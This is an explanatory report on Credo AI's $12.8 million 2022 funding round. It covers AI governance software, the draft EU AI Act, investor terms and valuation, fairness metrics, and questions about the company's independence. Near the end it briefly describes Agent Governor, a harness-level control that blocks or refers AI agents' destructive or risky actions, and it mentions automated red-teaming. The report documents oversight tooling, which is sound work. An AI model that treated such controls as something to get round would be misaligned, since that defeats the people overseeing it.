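# Credo AI's $12.8 million Series A for AI governance software, 2022

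## What was Credo AI, and what is AI governance software?

On 17 May 2022, Credo AI, a software company in San Francisco, announced a $12.8 million Series A led by the investment firm Sands Capital. A Series A is a startup's first large round of venture capital after its seed round. Credo AI sells AI governance software, which companies use to check their AI systems against laws, standards and their own policies, and to record those checks.

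AI governance is the set of rules, roles and checks an organisation uses to control how it builds, buys and uses AI. In its announcement, Credo AI (2022) named Mastercard and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman as its leading customers. Both had signed up while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft.

### The problem as the founders described it

A machine-learning model is a program that finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay or which applicant a recruiter should call. The engineers who build a model also test it, producing error rates, accuracy scores and statistical comparisons between groups. But in a large company, the compliance, risk, audit and legal departments answer for what the model does, and their staff often cannot tell from these results whether the company is breaking a lending law or its own policy.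 Navrina Singh, Credo AI's co-founder and chief executive, calls this gap an "oversight deficit" in *Credo AI Founder Navrina Singh on Responsible AI*, a podcast interview with the venture capital firm Madrona shortly before Credo AI's third anniversary.

The company had made the argument at greater length in September 2021, in comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was then preparing a framework for managing AI risk. Credo AI (2021) said that compliance and risk staff struggle to express their concerns in a form engineers can act on, and that engineers' metrics do not translate readily into business or legal terms. It called translation between the two "the single most important challenge facing AI right now". This is a large claim, and the company had a commercial interest in making it because it sells software for that translation. Credo AI based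 the claim on 18 months of work with more than 120 organisations, but gave no survey figures and named no cases.

Part of the argument holds regardless of the sales pitch, because many of the choices that shape a model are not technical. Somebody has to decide whether to use machine learning for a task, which data to train on, how to measure success and how well the model must perform. Singh (2022), in *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh*, gave a congressional subcommittee an example four months after the funding round. A lender checking whether its credit model is fair should compare how often the model approves women and men. A hospital with a model that looks for tumours in scans should compare how often the model is right for each sex, since some cancers are more common in one. An engineer can calculate either figure, but deciding which one matters, and how large a difference the company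 can accept, also takes people who know the law and the business.

Singh told the subcommittee about two failures. In the first, an AI system that set credit limits gave a wife a much lower limit than her husband, although they shared an address and a joint household income. In the second, a system that had learned mainly from men's résumés ranked applications lower if they contained the word "Women's". She said both failures hurt the business as well as the people concerned, because the lender turned away a good customer and the employer missed a good candidate. Singh named neither company and gave no figures, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. She also didn't say whether anyone had tested the credit system for differences between women and men. If nobody had, the problem was the missing test, and a clearer report for the compliance department would not have helped unless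 somebody had first required that test.

That second possibility is one reason Credo AI emphasized records so heavily. In its NIST comments, it complained that companies could seldom reconstruct who built an AI system, where the data came from, and what standard the team had committed to before seeing the results. The company argued that without such an audit trail, nobody can work out which decision led to a bad outcome, and people have little reason to make those decisions carefully in the first place.

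### Between MLOps and GRC

Companies already had MLOps (machine-learning operations) tools, which data scientists and engineers use to build, test, deploy and monitor models. By 2021 many vendors of these tools advertised "governance" features. Credo AI told NIST that in practice these features helped engineers explain a model's outputs, detect bias and notice data drift, a change in the incoming data that can make a model less accurate. The company accepted that such technical checks were necessary, but objected that they left out everyone who was not an engineer and examined the finished model but not the decisions behind it.

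The other type was governance, risk and compliance (GRC) software. Compliance officers, risk managers and internal auditors use it to list the company's legal duties and known risks, name a person responsible for each, and store the documents auditors will ask for. A GRC system can record that someone reviewed a model, but it does not test the model.

An AI governance platform is software that lists an organisation's AI systems, assigns requirements to each and stores the evidence that they are met. Singh described Credo AI's platform to Madrona as a bridge between MLOps tools and GRC. At a bank that uses a model to score loan applicants, for example, engineers would use an MLOps tool to retrain the model and to get a warning when this year's applicants no longer resemble last year's. The compliance department would keep the fair-lending rules in a GRC system, with an owner and a review date.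 The governance platform would assign the loan model the tests and procedures those rules call for, collect the results from the engineers, and turn them into a report the compliance officer can read. In Credo AI's product, the requirements come in "Policy Packs", and an open-source testing framework, Credo AI Lens, supplies many of the test results.

The platform was also useful for AI bought from outside suppliers. Many companies buy such AI and never see the model itself, so their own MLOps tools can do little with it. The company's launch release, *Credo AI Announces Responsible AI Governance Platform* (AIwire, 2022), lists a separate portal for assessing the risks of these third-party products.

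These products overlapped. Singh acknowledged in the interview that many MLOps vendors were adding more thorough tests for fairness, security and reliability. *Credo AI is hiring*, a recruitment post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the company's platform as a "governance, risk & compliance (GRC) product". The platform differed mainly in its audience, since it had to serve both an engineer and a lawyer looking at the same system. A larger MLOps or GRC vendor could try to do the same.

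The terminology was also unsettled. Singh told Madrona that buyers faced a "soup" of "AI governance", "AI assurance" and "responsible AI", and that the confusion slowed the market. Credo AI preferred "Responsible AI" in 2022. In her testimony, Singh defined it as AI that is performant, fair, transparent, safe and secure, privacy-preserving and auditable.

### From the founding to the general release

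Singh grew up in a small town in India, moved to the United States at 19 to study engineering, and spent almost 20 years building products at companies including Qualcomm and Microsoft. She traces her interest in the subject to a robotics project at one of her employers, where she watched robots work beside people in a factory and began to ask who was checking the machines. At Microsoft she ran a team that built conversational AI. She dates the idea for the company to 2018, during that work, in *Credo AI*, a question-and-answer piece published by its seed investor, Decibel.

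Eli Chen, the other founder, grew up in Taiwan and was an engineer at Netflix and Twitter, both early users of machine learning. Chen told Decibel about the $1 million prize Netflix offered to anyone who could improve its film recommendations by 10 percent. The contest produced better models, but customers also learned that outsiders could infer sensitive facts about them, such as their sexual orientation, and Netflix ended the programme over privacy concerns. Chen concluded that a model built to maximise one thing, such as revenue or clicks, will do so to the detriment of whatever its builders left out.

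The two founded Credo AI in March 2020, and a test version reached customers in 2021. The company operated in "stealth", the startup term for working without publicity, until 20 October 2021, when it disclosed that it had raised a total of $5.5 million from three venture investors, Decibel, AI Fund and Village Global. The release, published in AIwire as *Credo AI Emerges from Stealth to Help Organizations Build Ethical AI* (2021), mentions several unnamed Fortune 500 customers in finance, retail and high tech. Jon Sakoda, the founder of Decibel, joined the board, according to AI Business's *Credo AI raises $5.5m to build ethical AI governance platform*.

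General release followed in the last week of April 2022, three weeks before the Series A. In *Credo AI Announces the World's First Responsible AI Governance Platform*, Singh (2022) wrote that most AI governance until then had been manual, expensive and impossible to scale, and that "dozens" of companies were working with Credo AI, in finance, technology, insurance and government. The company had already announced a world's first governance platform the previous October, so the phrase is better read as advertising than as evidence of when such software first appeared. Around the same time, Singh became one of 27 members of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the US president, so she was advising on AI policy while selling software for complying with it.

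### The EU AI Act in draft

Singh warned in the launch post that "the days of self-governance are rapidly coming to an end". The strongest support for this warning was the EU AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, had proposed on 21 April 2021. As an EU regulation, it would apply directly in every member state. According to the Library of Congress's *European Union* (2021), the rules would cover any provider that put an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider was located, as well as providers and users outside the EU if the system's output was used inside it. An American bank or software company could therefore fall under the Act without an office in Europe.

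The draft sorted AI into four tiers by how people use it, and the European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021) gave examples of each. The Act would ban practices in the top tier, such as social scoring by governments. Companies could sell high-risk systems, the second tier, only after meeting a list of requirements. The third tier covered systems such as chatbots, whose users would have to know that they were dealing with a machine. Everything else, including spam filters and video games, would face no new duties, and the Commission expected the vast majority of AI systems to fall into this last tier.

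The market for governance software lay mostly in the second tier, high-risk systems. A system counted as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside inspection, such as a medical device, or if it served one of the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the law. The annex covered eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, policing and border control. The Commission's examples included software that sorts CVs and software that scores people for credit. Singh's examples of failures involved the same two uses.

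The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, would have to:

- run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use, and test the system against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance;
- train and test it on data that are "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", and examine the data for possible bias;
- write technical documentation before the sale and keep it up to date;
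- build in automatic logs of the system's operation;
- give users clear instructions, including the system's accuracy and its known risks;
- design the system so that a person can oversee it, override it and stop it;
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Companies that only used a high-risk system would have lighter duties. They would have to follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs under their control and report serious incidents. But a user that substantially modified the system, or sold it under its own name, would take on all of a provider's obligations.

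Before the sale, the provider would also have to complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the requirements. It would then sign a declaration, attach the CE mark also used on toys and electrical goods, and enter the system in a public EU database if its use is listed in the annex. A substantial change to the system would require a new assessment.

For software vendors, the important point was who would assess AI systems. Where AI was a safety component of a product, an independent body would inspect it, as existing product rules already required. For nearly all the uses listed in the annex, including hiring and credit, the provider would assess its own compliance. The exception was remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, which would need an outside assessor. The European Commission justified self-assessment partly by saying that expertise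 in auditing AI was "only now being accumulated". For banks, the assessment of credit-scoring systems would be part of their existing supervision.

Self-assessment would still be difficult. Three weeks after the proposal, the British government's data-ethics centre, which later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, published *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act highlights the need for an effective …* (2021). The centre pointed out that providers would have to judge for themselves whether their data were representative enough or their systems accurate enough. It warned that vague requirements combined with heavy penalties could burden small companies in particular, and that the standard methods and services needed for such checks did not yet exist. The centre had no software to sell, so its comments support Credo AI's case better than the company's own filings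 do. However, they support the need for agreed standards and auditors as much as the need for a software platform.

Under the European Commission's proposal, a company that used a banned practice or broke the data requirements could face a fine of up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. For a bank with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Breaches of the other requirements carried fines of up to €20 million or 4%, and giving authorities false or incomplete information carried fines of up to €10 million or 2%.

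None of this was law in May 2022. The European Parliament and the member states still had to agree on a text, and most of the duties would begin only 24 months after the Act entered into force, which happened in August 2024. The member states' negotiators already had a revised version by 29 November 2021, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), so a company that began to prepare in 2022 had to work from requirements that could still change.

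## Who invested the $12.8 million, and on what terms?

Credo AI (2022) named three investors in the $12.8 million round: Sands Capital, which led it, and Decibel and AI Fund, which had already invested in the seed round. They invested while the EU AI Act was still changing. The release omitted the company's valuation and the amount each firm paid. A figure Bloomberg published two years later suggests that the new money bought between a fifth and a quarter of the company.

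### The three firms

Sands Capital is an employee-owned investment firm near Washington, D.C., founded in 1992. It invests in both listed companies and startups, and it managed more than $54 billion at the end of 2024, according to *Sands Capital*, a profile by the medical-technology consortium MTEC. Its early-stage arm invests a total of $10 million to $15 million in each company, according to the investor directory F4 Fund. If Sands kept to that range with Credo AI, it probably supplied most of the Series A, though part of its total may have come in a later round.

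Scott Frederick, then a partner at Sands, spoke for the firm in the announcement. He had earlier been a corporate lawyer, the chief operating officer of a startup, and a partner at the venture firm New Enterprise Associates, where he ran business development and federal initiatives. These details come from Credo AI's *Scott Frederick*, a speaker profile for the company's annual summit.

Decibel already had a seat on Credo AI's board. When it first invested in 2021, it called the product "an industry first" that came at a much-needed time. AI Fund is a venture studio started by the computer scientist Andrew Ng. Neither the release nor the chief executive's post, *Credo AI Announces $12.8M Series A Funding Round for Responsible AI* (Singh, 2022), mentions Village Global, the third seed investor. The most likely explanation is that Village Global didn't buy more shares. It would then have kept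 its existing shares, but they would make up a smaller part of the company. *Credo AI IPO*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for private-company shares, still listed Village Global as a major investor in July 2025.

### The reasons Frederick gave

In 2022 Frederick said that AI could cause "irreparable damage to our society" without proper governance. He also repeated the company's argument about the gap between technical and business staff, and said that bridging it kept a customer's AI in line with its industry's standards.

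By July 2024 he was a managing partner, and he put more weight on the number of rules. He told Bloomberg that a global company could not follow all the regulations and guidelines on its own, and would need a platform that understood "this regulatory lattice". He also said in Credo AI's release on the 2024 round that Credo AI had "successfully guided numerous organizations", but did not name any.

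An investor's praise in a press release is weak evidence that a product works. Sands owned part of Credo AI and stood to gain if customers and later investors thought well of it, and a firm with doubts would be unlikely to mention them in the announcement of its investment. The investment itself is somewhat stronger evidence, because Sands presumably saw accounts and contracts that outsiders did not. But venture firms expect many of their investments to fail and a few to make up for the losses, so Sands could have thought the deal worthwhile without thinking Credo AI would probably succeed.

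### The plans and the customers

Credo AI said it would spend the money on product development, a "go-to-market" team (sales, marketing and customer support) and its policy staff, who worked on emerging standards and regulations. Singh wrote in a post that the product work would include open-source tests as well as the paid platform. Neither statement included a budget for any of these.

Policy staff are unusual for a software company at this stage. Credo AI's product consisted partly of laws and standards rewritten as checks, so the company needed policy staff to follow drafts of new ones. These staff could also argue for rules that would give customers a reason to buy the software.

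Of the two customers named in the release, only Mastercard supplied a statement. JoAnn Stonier, its chief data officer, said the platform would extend the company's existing governance and that such partnerships helped it bring products to market faster. She gave no example or measurement. The release lists Northrop Grumman as a customer without further detail and identifies the other customers only by industry. In her 2023 interview with Madrona, Singh ranked financial services, insurance and human resources as the strongest sectors. She said banks and other financial companies used the platform for models that detect fraud or money laundering, score risks and decide on credit.

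Credo AI did not disclose its revenue, losses, number of paying customers or the size of any contract. A press release can list a large company as a customer whether that company has a small trial or a contract covering every model it runs.

### The price

Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that a new funding round valued Credo AI at $101 million, "about double" its valuation in 2022. That implies a 2022 valuation of roughly $50 million, but Bloomberg did not say whether this was post-money, which would include the $12.8 million investment, or pre-money, which would exclude it. The investors' $12.8 million would have bought a larger stake if the figure was post-money.

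- If $50.5 million was the post-money valuation, the new investment bought 12.8 ÷ 50.5, or about 25% of the company.
- If it was the pre-money valuation, the company was worth 50.5 + 12.8 = $63.3 million after the round, and the new investment bought 12.8 ÷ 63.3, or about 20%.

One other figure weakly supports the lower share. The startup-jobs site Wellfound lists, without a source, a valuation of $62.8 million for the May 2022 round, which is exactly what a pre-money valuation of $50 million plus the $12.8 million raised would produce. Clay's *How Much Did Credo AI Raise?* (2025), a page from a sales-data company, gives about $50.5 million, but this looks like Bloomberg's figure divided by two, in which case it adds no new evidence.

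GetLatka's *Credo AI revenue & funding*, an entry in a database of software companies, puts revenue at $1.7 million in May 2022, again without a recorded source. If that figure is roughly right, the investors valued the company at about 30 times its annual revenue, a price based mostly on the growth they expected.

The percentage is also only part of the terms. Series A investors usually buy preferred shares, which let them recover their money before founders and employees receive anything from a sale. If the new investors owned 25% and Credo AI later sold for $20 million, their share of the price would be $5 million, but with a standard right to recover their money first, they could take $12.8 million instead. Credo AI published nothing about such rights, or about whether Sands received a board seat.

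### A gap of $2 million

Credo AI's announced seed money and Series A come to $18.3 million. In July 2024, the company said that $21 million in new capital had brought its total to $41.3 million, so it must have raised $20.3 million before that. The announced amounts do not account for the other $2 million.

The likeliest source is Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that works mainly for the US government. In May 2023 Booz Allen announced that its venture arm, which has $100 million to invest, had made a "strategic investment" in Credo AI. According to Washington Technology's *Booz Allen invests in 'responsible' AI company*, the two companies did not disclose the terms. If Booz Allen supplied the whole missing amount, the funding history looks like this:

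| Date | Investment | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| October 2021 (disclosed) | Seed round | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| May 2022 | Series A | $12.8 million | $18.3 million |
| May 2023 | Booz Allen Ventures | $2.0 million (inferred) | $20.3 million |
| July 2024 | New round | $21.0 million | $41.3 million |

This would also explain why some databases show a larger Series A. They may have counted Booz Allen's money as part of the earlier round. Clay lists the round as $14.8 million, which is 12.8 plus 2.0, and StartupIntros' *Series A funding round for Credo AI raising $15M in May 2022* appears to round the same figure up. StartupIntros also counts four investors, one more than the announcement named. This is all inference. Neither company has confirmed an amount, and Village Global or another investor could have supplied part of the $2 million.

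Booz Allen, which described itself as the largest provider of AI services to the federal government, planned to use Credo AI's Policy Packs to apply federal and agency rules to the AI systems it built for clients. This gave Credo AI a route to government agencies, which a startup with a few dozen employees would have struggled to reach by itself. By 2024 Credo AI was naming Booz Allen as a customer, but that listing is harder to interpret because Booz Allen's shares in Credo AI gave it a reason to buy that other companies did not have.

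### The 2024 round

CrimsoNox Capital, Mozilla Ventures and FPV Ventures joined the $21 million round as new investors. Sands, Decibel, AI Fund and Booz Allen invested again. Their return is a mildly good sign because existing investors know a company better than newcomers do, although they also had earlier stakes to protect.

Bloomberg reported that CrimsoNox led the round and called it a venture capital firm in Singapore. But Fundable's directory entry, *CrimsoNox Capital*, describes it as the investment office of a single Southeast Asian family, with healthcare companies among its few other holdings. Its chief executive, Gan Yong Aik, co-founded it in 2015 after 17 years at Goldman Sachs, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Gan Yong Aik*. Mozilla Ventures is the investment arm of Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla was already connected to Credo AI through Singh, who, as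 AIwire (2021) noted, was on the Mozilla Foundation's executive board when the company came out of stealth. FPV Ventures is a San Francisco firm founded in 2022.

Credo AI called the money "new capital" and did not give the round a letter, though Clay labels it a Series B. The plans were much the same as in 2022, with more spending on sales and product. The main addition was software connecting the platform to the tools engineers use to run machine-learning and large language models, so the platform could collect evidence automatically. Credo AI now named four customers, keeping Mastercard and Northrop Grumman on the list and adding Booz Allen and Ruffalo Noel Levitz, which helps universities recruit students and raise funds.

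Earlier shareholders gained less than the doubled valuation suggests, because part of the increase was cash from new investors. If both of Bloomberg's valuations were post-money, Credo AI's value rose 58%, from $50.5 million just after the 2022 round to $80 million just before the 2024 investment. If both were pre-money, it rose 60% between those points, from $63.3 million to $101 million. Any shares the company issued between the rounds, to Booz Allen or to employees, would make the gain per share smaller still.

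Credo AI also said it had tripled its revenue and headcount in a year. SiliconANGLE's *Credo AI raises $21M to help enterprises deploy AI safely and responsibly* noted that the company gave no specifics. Without a starting figure, tripled revenue could mean $3 million or $30 million.

The headcount claim is easier to check, and it doesn't fit well with the numbers GetLatka collected from LinkedIn: 21 employees in December 2022, 36 in December 2023 and 52 in October 2024. By those figures, the staff grew to about two and a half times its size in 22 months. LinkedIn counts are imprecise and can miss contractors, and GetLatka is not a careful source, since its entry omits the 2024 round. Still, the counts would have to be far off for the company's claim to hold.

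### No later round by December 2026

No further funding round or sale of Credo AI had become public by early December 2026. A June 2026 profile on the jobs site Simplify dates the last investment to 2024 and gives two different funding totals, $39.3 million and $41.3 million.

The company was still operating under its own name in 2026. Kumar (2026), in *Navrina Singh wins Wisconsin Alumni Association’s 2026 Luminary Award*, described Singh in August as Credo AI's founder, and Credo AI invited customers to an event in New York on 22 October (*The AI Trust Summit 2026*). Earlier in the year, Credo AI had signed a memorandum of understanding with G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, to promote responsible AI in the Global South. The memorandum is a cooperation agreement and does not involve a purchase of shares.

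Two years and four months without a new round is a long time for a startup that spends more than it earns. At an assumed $200,000 each, including overheads, 52 employees would cost roughly $10 million a year, so $21 million would last about two years without revenue. By late 2026, Credo AI was therefore probably relying at least partly on revenue from customers, unless it had cut costs or raised money privately. Private companies do not have to announce every investment, as the unexplained $2 million shows. There is no valuation more recent than the $101 million of July 2024.

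## How does the software check an AI system against a rule?

In 2022 and 2023, staff at a company using Credo AI's platform registered an AI system, chose the Policy Packs that set its requirements, ran tests and documented their procedures, and generated reports from the results. The software measured only part of the system's compliance, and the rest of the assessment depended on what employees wrote about their own work.

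### From registration to report

Suppose a bank wants to check a model that decides on personal loans. An employee first registers the "use case", meaning the model and the job it does. The job matters because the same model could fall under different rules in lending and in marketing. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) compared ten commercial governance platforms and found that a typical entry gives the system's name, purpose and owner, its model and data sources, and whether it is in use. Staff supply this information, so if the employee describes the loan model as a marketing tool, the bank may check it against the wrong rules.

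The bank then applies one or more Policy Packs. Each is a law, standard or company policy that Credo AI's staff have rewritten as technical and procedural requirements. Technical requirements are things to measure, such as the difference in approval rates between two groups, and procedural requirements are actions to take, such as a review by the legal department before launch. Credo AI describes the packs as "checklists of actionable steps". They also contain report templates, according to *Credo AI Responsible AI Governance Platform*, an entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's catalogue of AI tools.

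Customers could also turn their own rules into packs. The OECD's *Credo AI Governance Platform* (2024) describes a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) that had managed its checks in Excel and Word. With custom packs, its engineers no longer had to collect requirements from the governance team or write code for the standard bias tests. The case study reports that models got through the process faster, but gives no times.

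For the technical requirements, the bank's engineers could use Credo AI Lens, a free package for the programming language Python. Puletti (2023), in *Credo AI Lens™*, demonstrates it on a model that predicts credit defaults:

1. The engineer puts the model and a set of test data into a standard format. The data include what actually happened to each borrower and a "sensitive feature", such as sex or race.
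2. The engineer chooses the tests. If the company also has the paid platform, the Policy Pack supplies the list.
3. Lens runs the model on the test data and calculates the results.
4. A single command sends the results to the platform, which stores them as "evidence".

Lens was partly a collection of other people's open-source tests behind one interface. Its official tests covered accuracy and other measures of performance, differences in performance or outcomes between groups, the influence of each input on the model's predictions, and basic statistics about the dataset. It could also look for inputs that act as proxies for a sensitive feature, as a postcode can for race.

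By default, the model and the data stayed in the customer's own systems, as Ian Eisenberg, Credo AI's head of data science, explained in a 2022 talk (Eisenberg (2023), in *Credo AI DS head on operationalizing responsible AI*). The bank could therefore test its model without handing over applicants' records. But Credo AI would normally see the results without the data, so it could not judge the quality of the test data.

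A test can't measure whether the legal department reviewed the model properly, so someone has to answer a question or attach a document. AIwire (2022) calls this part of the process the "interrogation of development processes". The platform also logs the decisions made along the way, according to Credo AI's *Create Artifacts for Audit*. The log helps an auditor find out who approved the training data, but it doesn't show that the approval was justified.

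Finally, the platform turns all this into reports. Singh told Madrona that executives would see a dashboard of risks, audit teams a transparency or disclosure report, and regulators an impact assessment. A company could also publish a version for consumers. She said customers connected the platform to their monitoring systems to keep checking a model in use, and she rejected the idea of a single check before launch. Ongoing checks depend on recent data. The reinsurer could compile the data it needed only every three months, so its bias tests always ran on the previous quarter's figures.

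### Choosing the metric

Before the software can compare a result with a limit, someone has to decide which result to use. In her 2022 testimony, Singh divided fairness measures into two kinds. Parity of outcomes means a system gives a benefit, such as a loan or a job recommendation, to different groups at similar rates. Parity of performance means the system is equally accurate for each group.

In a hypothetical example, a bank tests its loan model on 1,000 women and 1,000 men. The bank's own policy requires the women's approval rate to be at least 0.8 times the men's. The bank also knows which applicants would repay.

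| Invented figures | Women | Men | Women ÷ men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Approved | 300 | 400 | |
| **Approval rate** | **30%** | **40%** | **0.75** |
| Applicants who would repay | 360 | 480 | |
| Approved among those who would repay | 270 | 360 | |
| **Approval rate among those who would repay** | **75%** | **75%** | **1.00** |

The model fails on parity of outcomes because 0.75 is below 0.8. It passes on this measure of parity of performance because it approves the same share of good borrowers in each group. Both calculations are correct, but the second figure is harder to obtain because a bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

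The failed test doesn't determine what the bank should do either. The bank could raise the ratio to 0.8 by approving 20 more women or by rejecting 25 more men, but rejecting more men wouldn't get any more women a loan.

In Singh's testimony, the lender needs parity of outcomes and the hospital needs parity of performance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hospital scans 10,000 women and 10,000 men for breast cancer, and that 100 of the women and 10 of the men have the disease. The detector misses 10 of the women's cancers and one of the men's. That is 10% in each group, so it passes. The same detector would badly fail the lender's test. Leaving false alarms aside, it finds cancer in 9 men and 90 women, a ratio of 0.1, but the ratio is low only because breast cancer is much rarer in men.

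The men's result is also based on very few patients. One more missed cancer would double their miss rate to 20%, so the hospital would need scans from many more men with the disease before it could rely on the comparison.

The type of error that matters most depends on how the system is used. Singh pointed out that a missed cancer can kill, so a hospital may care most about false negatives. For a phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face, the worse mistake is a false positive, which lets a stranger in.

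The choice varies even within Credo AI's own material. Puletti's credit demonstration uses "equal opportunity", a standard measure of parity of performance, although Singh had told Congress just over three months earlier that credit called for parity of outcomes. The demonstration was only meant to teach engineers the software, but a bank that copied it would have tested for something different from what Singh recommended.

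### The claim of independence

When Credo AI announced the Series A, Singh wrote that the company was moving towards its goal of becoming "The Seal of Good AI", and mentioned certifying systems and people. In the Madrona interview, she called Credo AI an "independent third party" that could make AI more transparent.

A seal is useful to outsiders only if the company that awards it is free to refuse. Credo AI's customers pay for the platform and help choose the metrics. Singh testified that the company works with them "to align on the exact metrics". In many cases customers also supply the test data. Singh told Madrona that Credo AI had worked with data vendors to create its own test data for some widely used applications, but that customers who wanted to standardise their governance or comply with a law used their own data and were "not looking for that independent check".

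Two case studies show how much the process can differ between customers. The OECD's *Credo AI Transparency Reports* describes a facial recognition company that wanted to show clients that its identity checks worked equally well for different groups. Credo AI helped assemble a varied set of photographs that the company had never used. The tests compared more than 100 million pairs of images, and the report gave error rates for combinations of demographic groups. This is fairly close to an outside test, because the company could not have tuned its system to those photographs. According to the case study, the photographs did not capture how faces change with age and had too little variety in image quality.

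The other customer, a hiring startup, needed a bias audit under a New York City law. It used self-reported data on race and gender, according to the OECD's *Credo AI Policy Packs* (2024). Credo AI's staff then reviewed the resulting report, and the case study calls this a "third-party review". But Credo AI had also written the Policy Pack and sold the startup the platform, so it was partly reviewing its own product's output.

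Neither case study names the customer, and the OECD says it doesn't vet the tools in its catalogue. Credo AI also sells a four-to-six-week service that assesses a customer's governance and prepares the customer for an audit (Credo AI's *AI Governance AI audit & assessment*). This is legitimate consulting work, but it gives Credo AI a reason to keep the client happy.

Credo AI responds to the point about metrics by saying that fairness has no single definition. Singh testified that the definition has to depend on context, and that the organisation building a system should have a say in what counts as acceptable performance. The loan and tumour examples support her, because an outsider who applied one formula everywhere would get some cases badly wrong. The customer also usually knows most about how it uses the system.

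This explains why the customer must be involved, but not who checks the customer's choice. The hypothetical bank above could switch to the measure it passes and report that its model is fair. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors apply accounting standards set by other bodies. Singh told Congress that AI had no such standards yet, and that companies had to develop and justify their own measures. She asked for context-specific standards and for laws requiring companies to disclose how their systems behave. Both would make it harder to pick a convenient measure. Without them, a good report from the platform showed that a system had met requirements its owner had helped select.

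### What outside researchers have found

The largest study of such tools, *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI and included 27 interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. It found that the tools often fell short of supporting accountability, which the paper uses to mean that the people responsible for a system face judgement for what it does.

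Most of the tools helped auditors set standards or measure performance. Very few helped them get a company's data or press for changes after an audit, and only two were for communicating the results. Lack of access to data was among the most frequent complaints. One auditor from a civil society group said the people given access were usually those "willing to say nice things" about the technology. The study also warned that companies' internal audits, which get better access, can produce false assurance.

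Credo AI's platform mostly does what the existing tools already did. It sets requirements, collects measurements and adds reports, but the customer decides whether to publish a bad result or fix the system. However, several interviewees felt that legal and compliance staff were cut off from engineers, which is the problem Credo AI says it solves. The interviewees may not represent auditors in general, because they came from the researchers' own networks and referrals, and 22 of the 27 interviews were with people in North America.

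*PASTA*, a paper by Yang and colleagues, places Credo AI among the platforms that check compliance mainly through questionnaires, with a separate form for each regulation. Its table lists automated model testing for eight of the ten products, but not for Credo AI. That may understate the product, because the table counts only features that a vendor explicitly advertises, and Credo AI has since advertised "automated red-teaming", in which software attacks an AI system to find weaknesses. Yang and colleagues were also presenting their own compliance tool.

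They add that vendors typically keep the workings of these platforms confidential. Credo AI doesn't publish its prices either. The annual prices in the table include $14,000 for Vanta and $170,000 for Collibra. An outside researcher would therefore struggle to access the product, let alone examine how it reaches a result.

No outside study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested whether Credo AI's platform gives the right answers. *Traccia* (2026), a paper presenting a rival platform, compares the features of Credo AI and seven other products. The market research firm Forrester named Credo AI a leader in AI governance software in 2025, as Credo AI advertises on its website, but a ranking of vendors for buyers is not a test of accuracy.

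The closest evidence concerns simpler products. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined publicly available tools for identifying developers' duties under the Act. It found them useful for early orientation but unreliable for compliance. They handled risk classification more consistently than the duties that continue through a system's life. According to the study, a wrong risk label at the start can affect what developers document and which safeguards managers pay for. A large company's governance platform does much more than these checkers, but the same problem can arise if staff register a system incorrectly.

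Someone could test Credo AI's platform directly by comparing its scores with the judgements of human experts. Yang and colleagues did this with their own tool and found a correlation of about 0.63 for policy violations, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Someone could also register several systems with known faults on the platform and count how many it catches. Credo AI would probably have to cooperate with either test.

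### From testing models to controlling agents

Puletti's demonstration of Lens used a table of borrowers and known outcomes. This method was poorly suited to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. A chatbot has no approval rate, and a company that rents one usually can't inspect the model or its training data.

Credo AI opened early access to its GenAI Trust Toolkit in March 2023. Singh told Madrona that it included Policy Packs on copyright, new tests in Lens for toxic language, filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and a separate tool to help employees judge their prompts. She also said that nobody understood the risks of large language models and that Credo AI did not claim to have solved them.

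*Introducing GenAI Guardrails* (Shattuck, 2023) describes a broader set of features that the company released in May. They included a register of generative AI uses, dashboards showing how employees used the tools, and a protected environment for experiments. Many of these features controlled how a company used a model and did not require access to the model itself.

Credo AI now labels Lens "no longer maintained" on its project page but gives no reason there. The last release came out on 3 May 2023, eight days before the generative AI features, according to RepositoryStats' *credo-ai / credoai_lens* (2025). The code last changed in June 2024. Only 46 users had bookmarked Lens on the code-hosting site GitHub by January 2025, and the timing of the last release suggests that the company had moved its attention to generative AI.

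The end of Lens also weakens one of Credo AI's better arguments for trusting its results. Puletti had written that no trustworthy assessment tool should exist "without full transparency", because outsiders need to be able to find errors in the methods. Anyone can still read the old code, but they can learn little from it about how the current platform works.

By 2025, customers were also starting to use AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as databases and web browsers. In September 2025, Credo AI previewed a register of agents. In July 2026 it introduced Agent Governor, which *Introducing Credo AI Agent Governor* (Aldana, 2026) describes as a research preview for a small group of customers. Agent Governor works inside the "harness", the software that runs an agent and determines which tools it can access. The first version supports Claude Code, Anthropic's programming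 agent.

An administrator installs a permissive, balanced or strict policy. Agent Governor applies it at points such as the start of a session and before and after each use of a tool, when it can allow the action, block it, refer it to a person or give the agent advice. Under the balanced policy, an agent fixing a security bug could read the program's code but not the stored passwords. Agent Governor would block a destructive command, and a person would have to approve any new outside software above a set level of risk. Agent Governor also records each decision and the version of the policy it used.

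The 2022 platform collected evidence that people had followed a rule, while Agent Governor applies the rule before the agent acts, so less depends on employees' answers. The customer still picks the policy, and Credo AI's announcement includes no figures for how often the software blocks harmless actions or lets harmful ones through.

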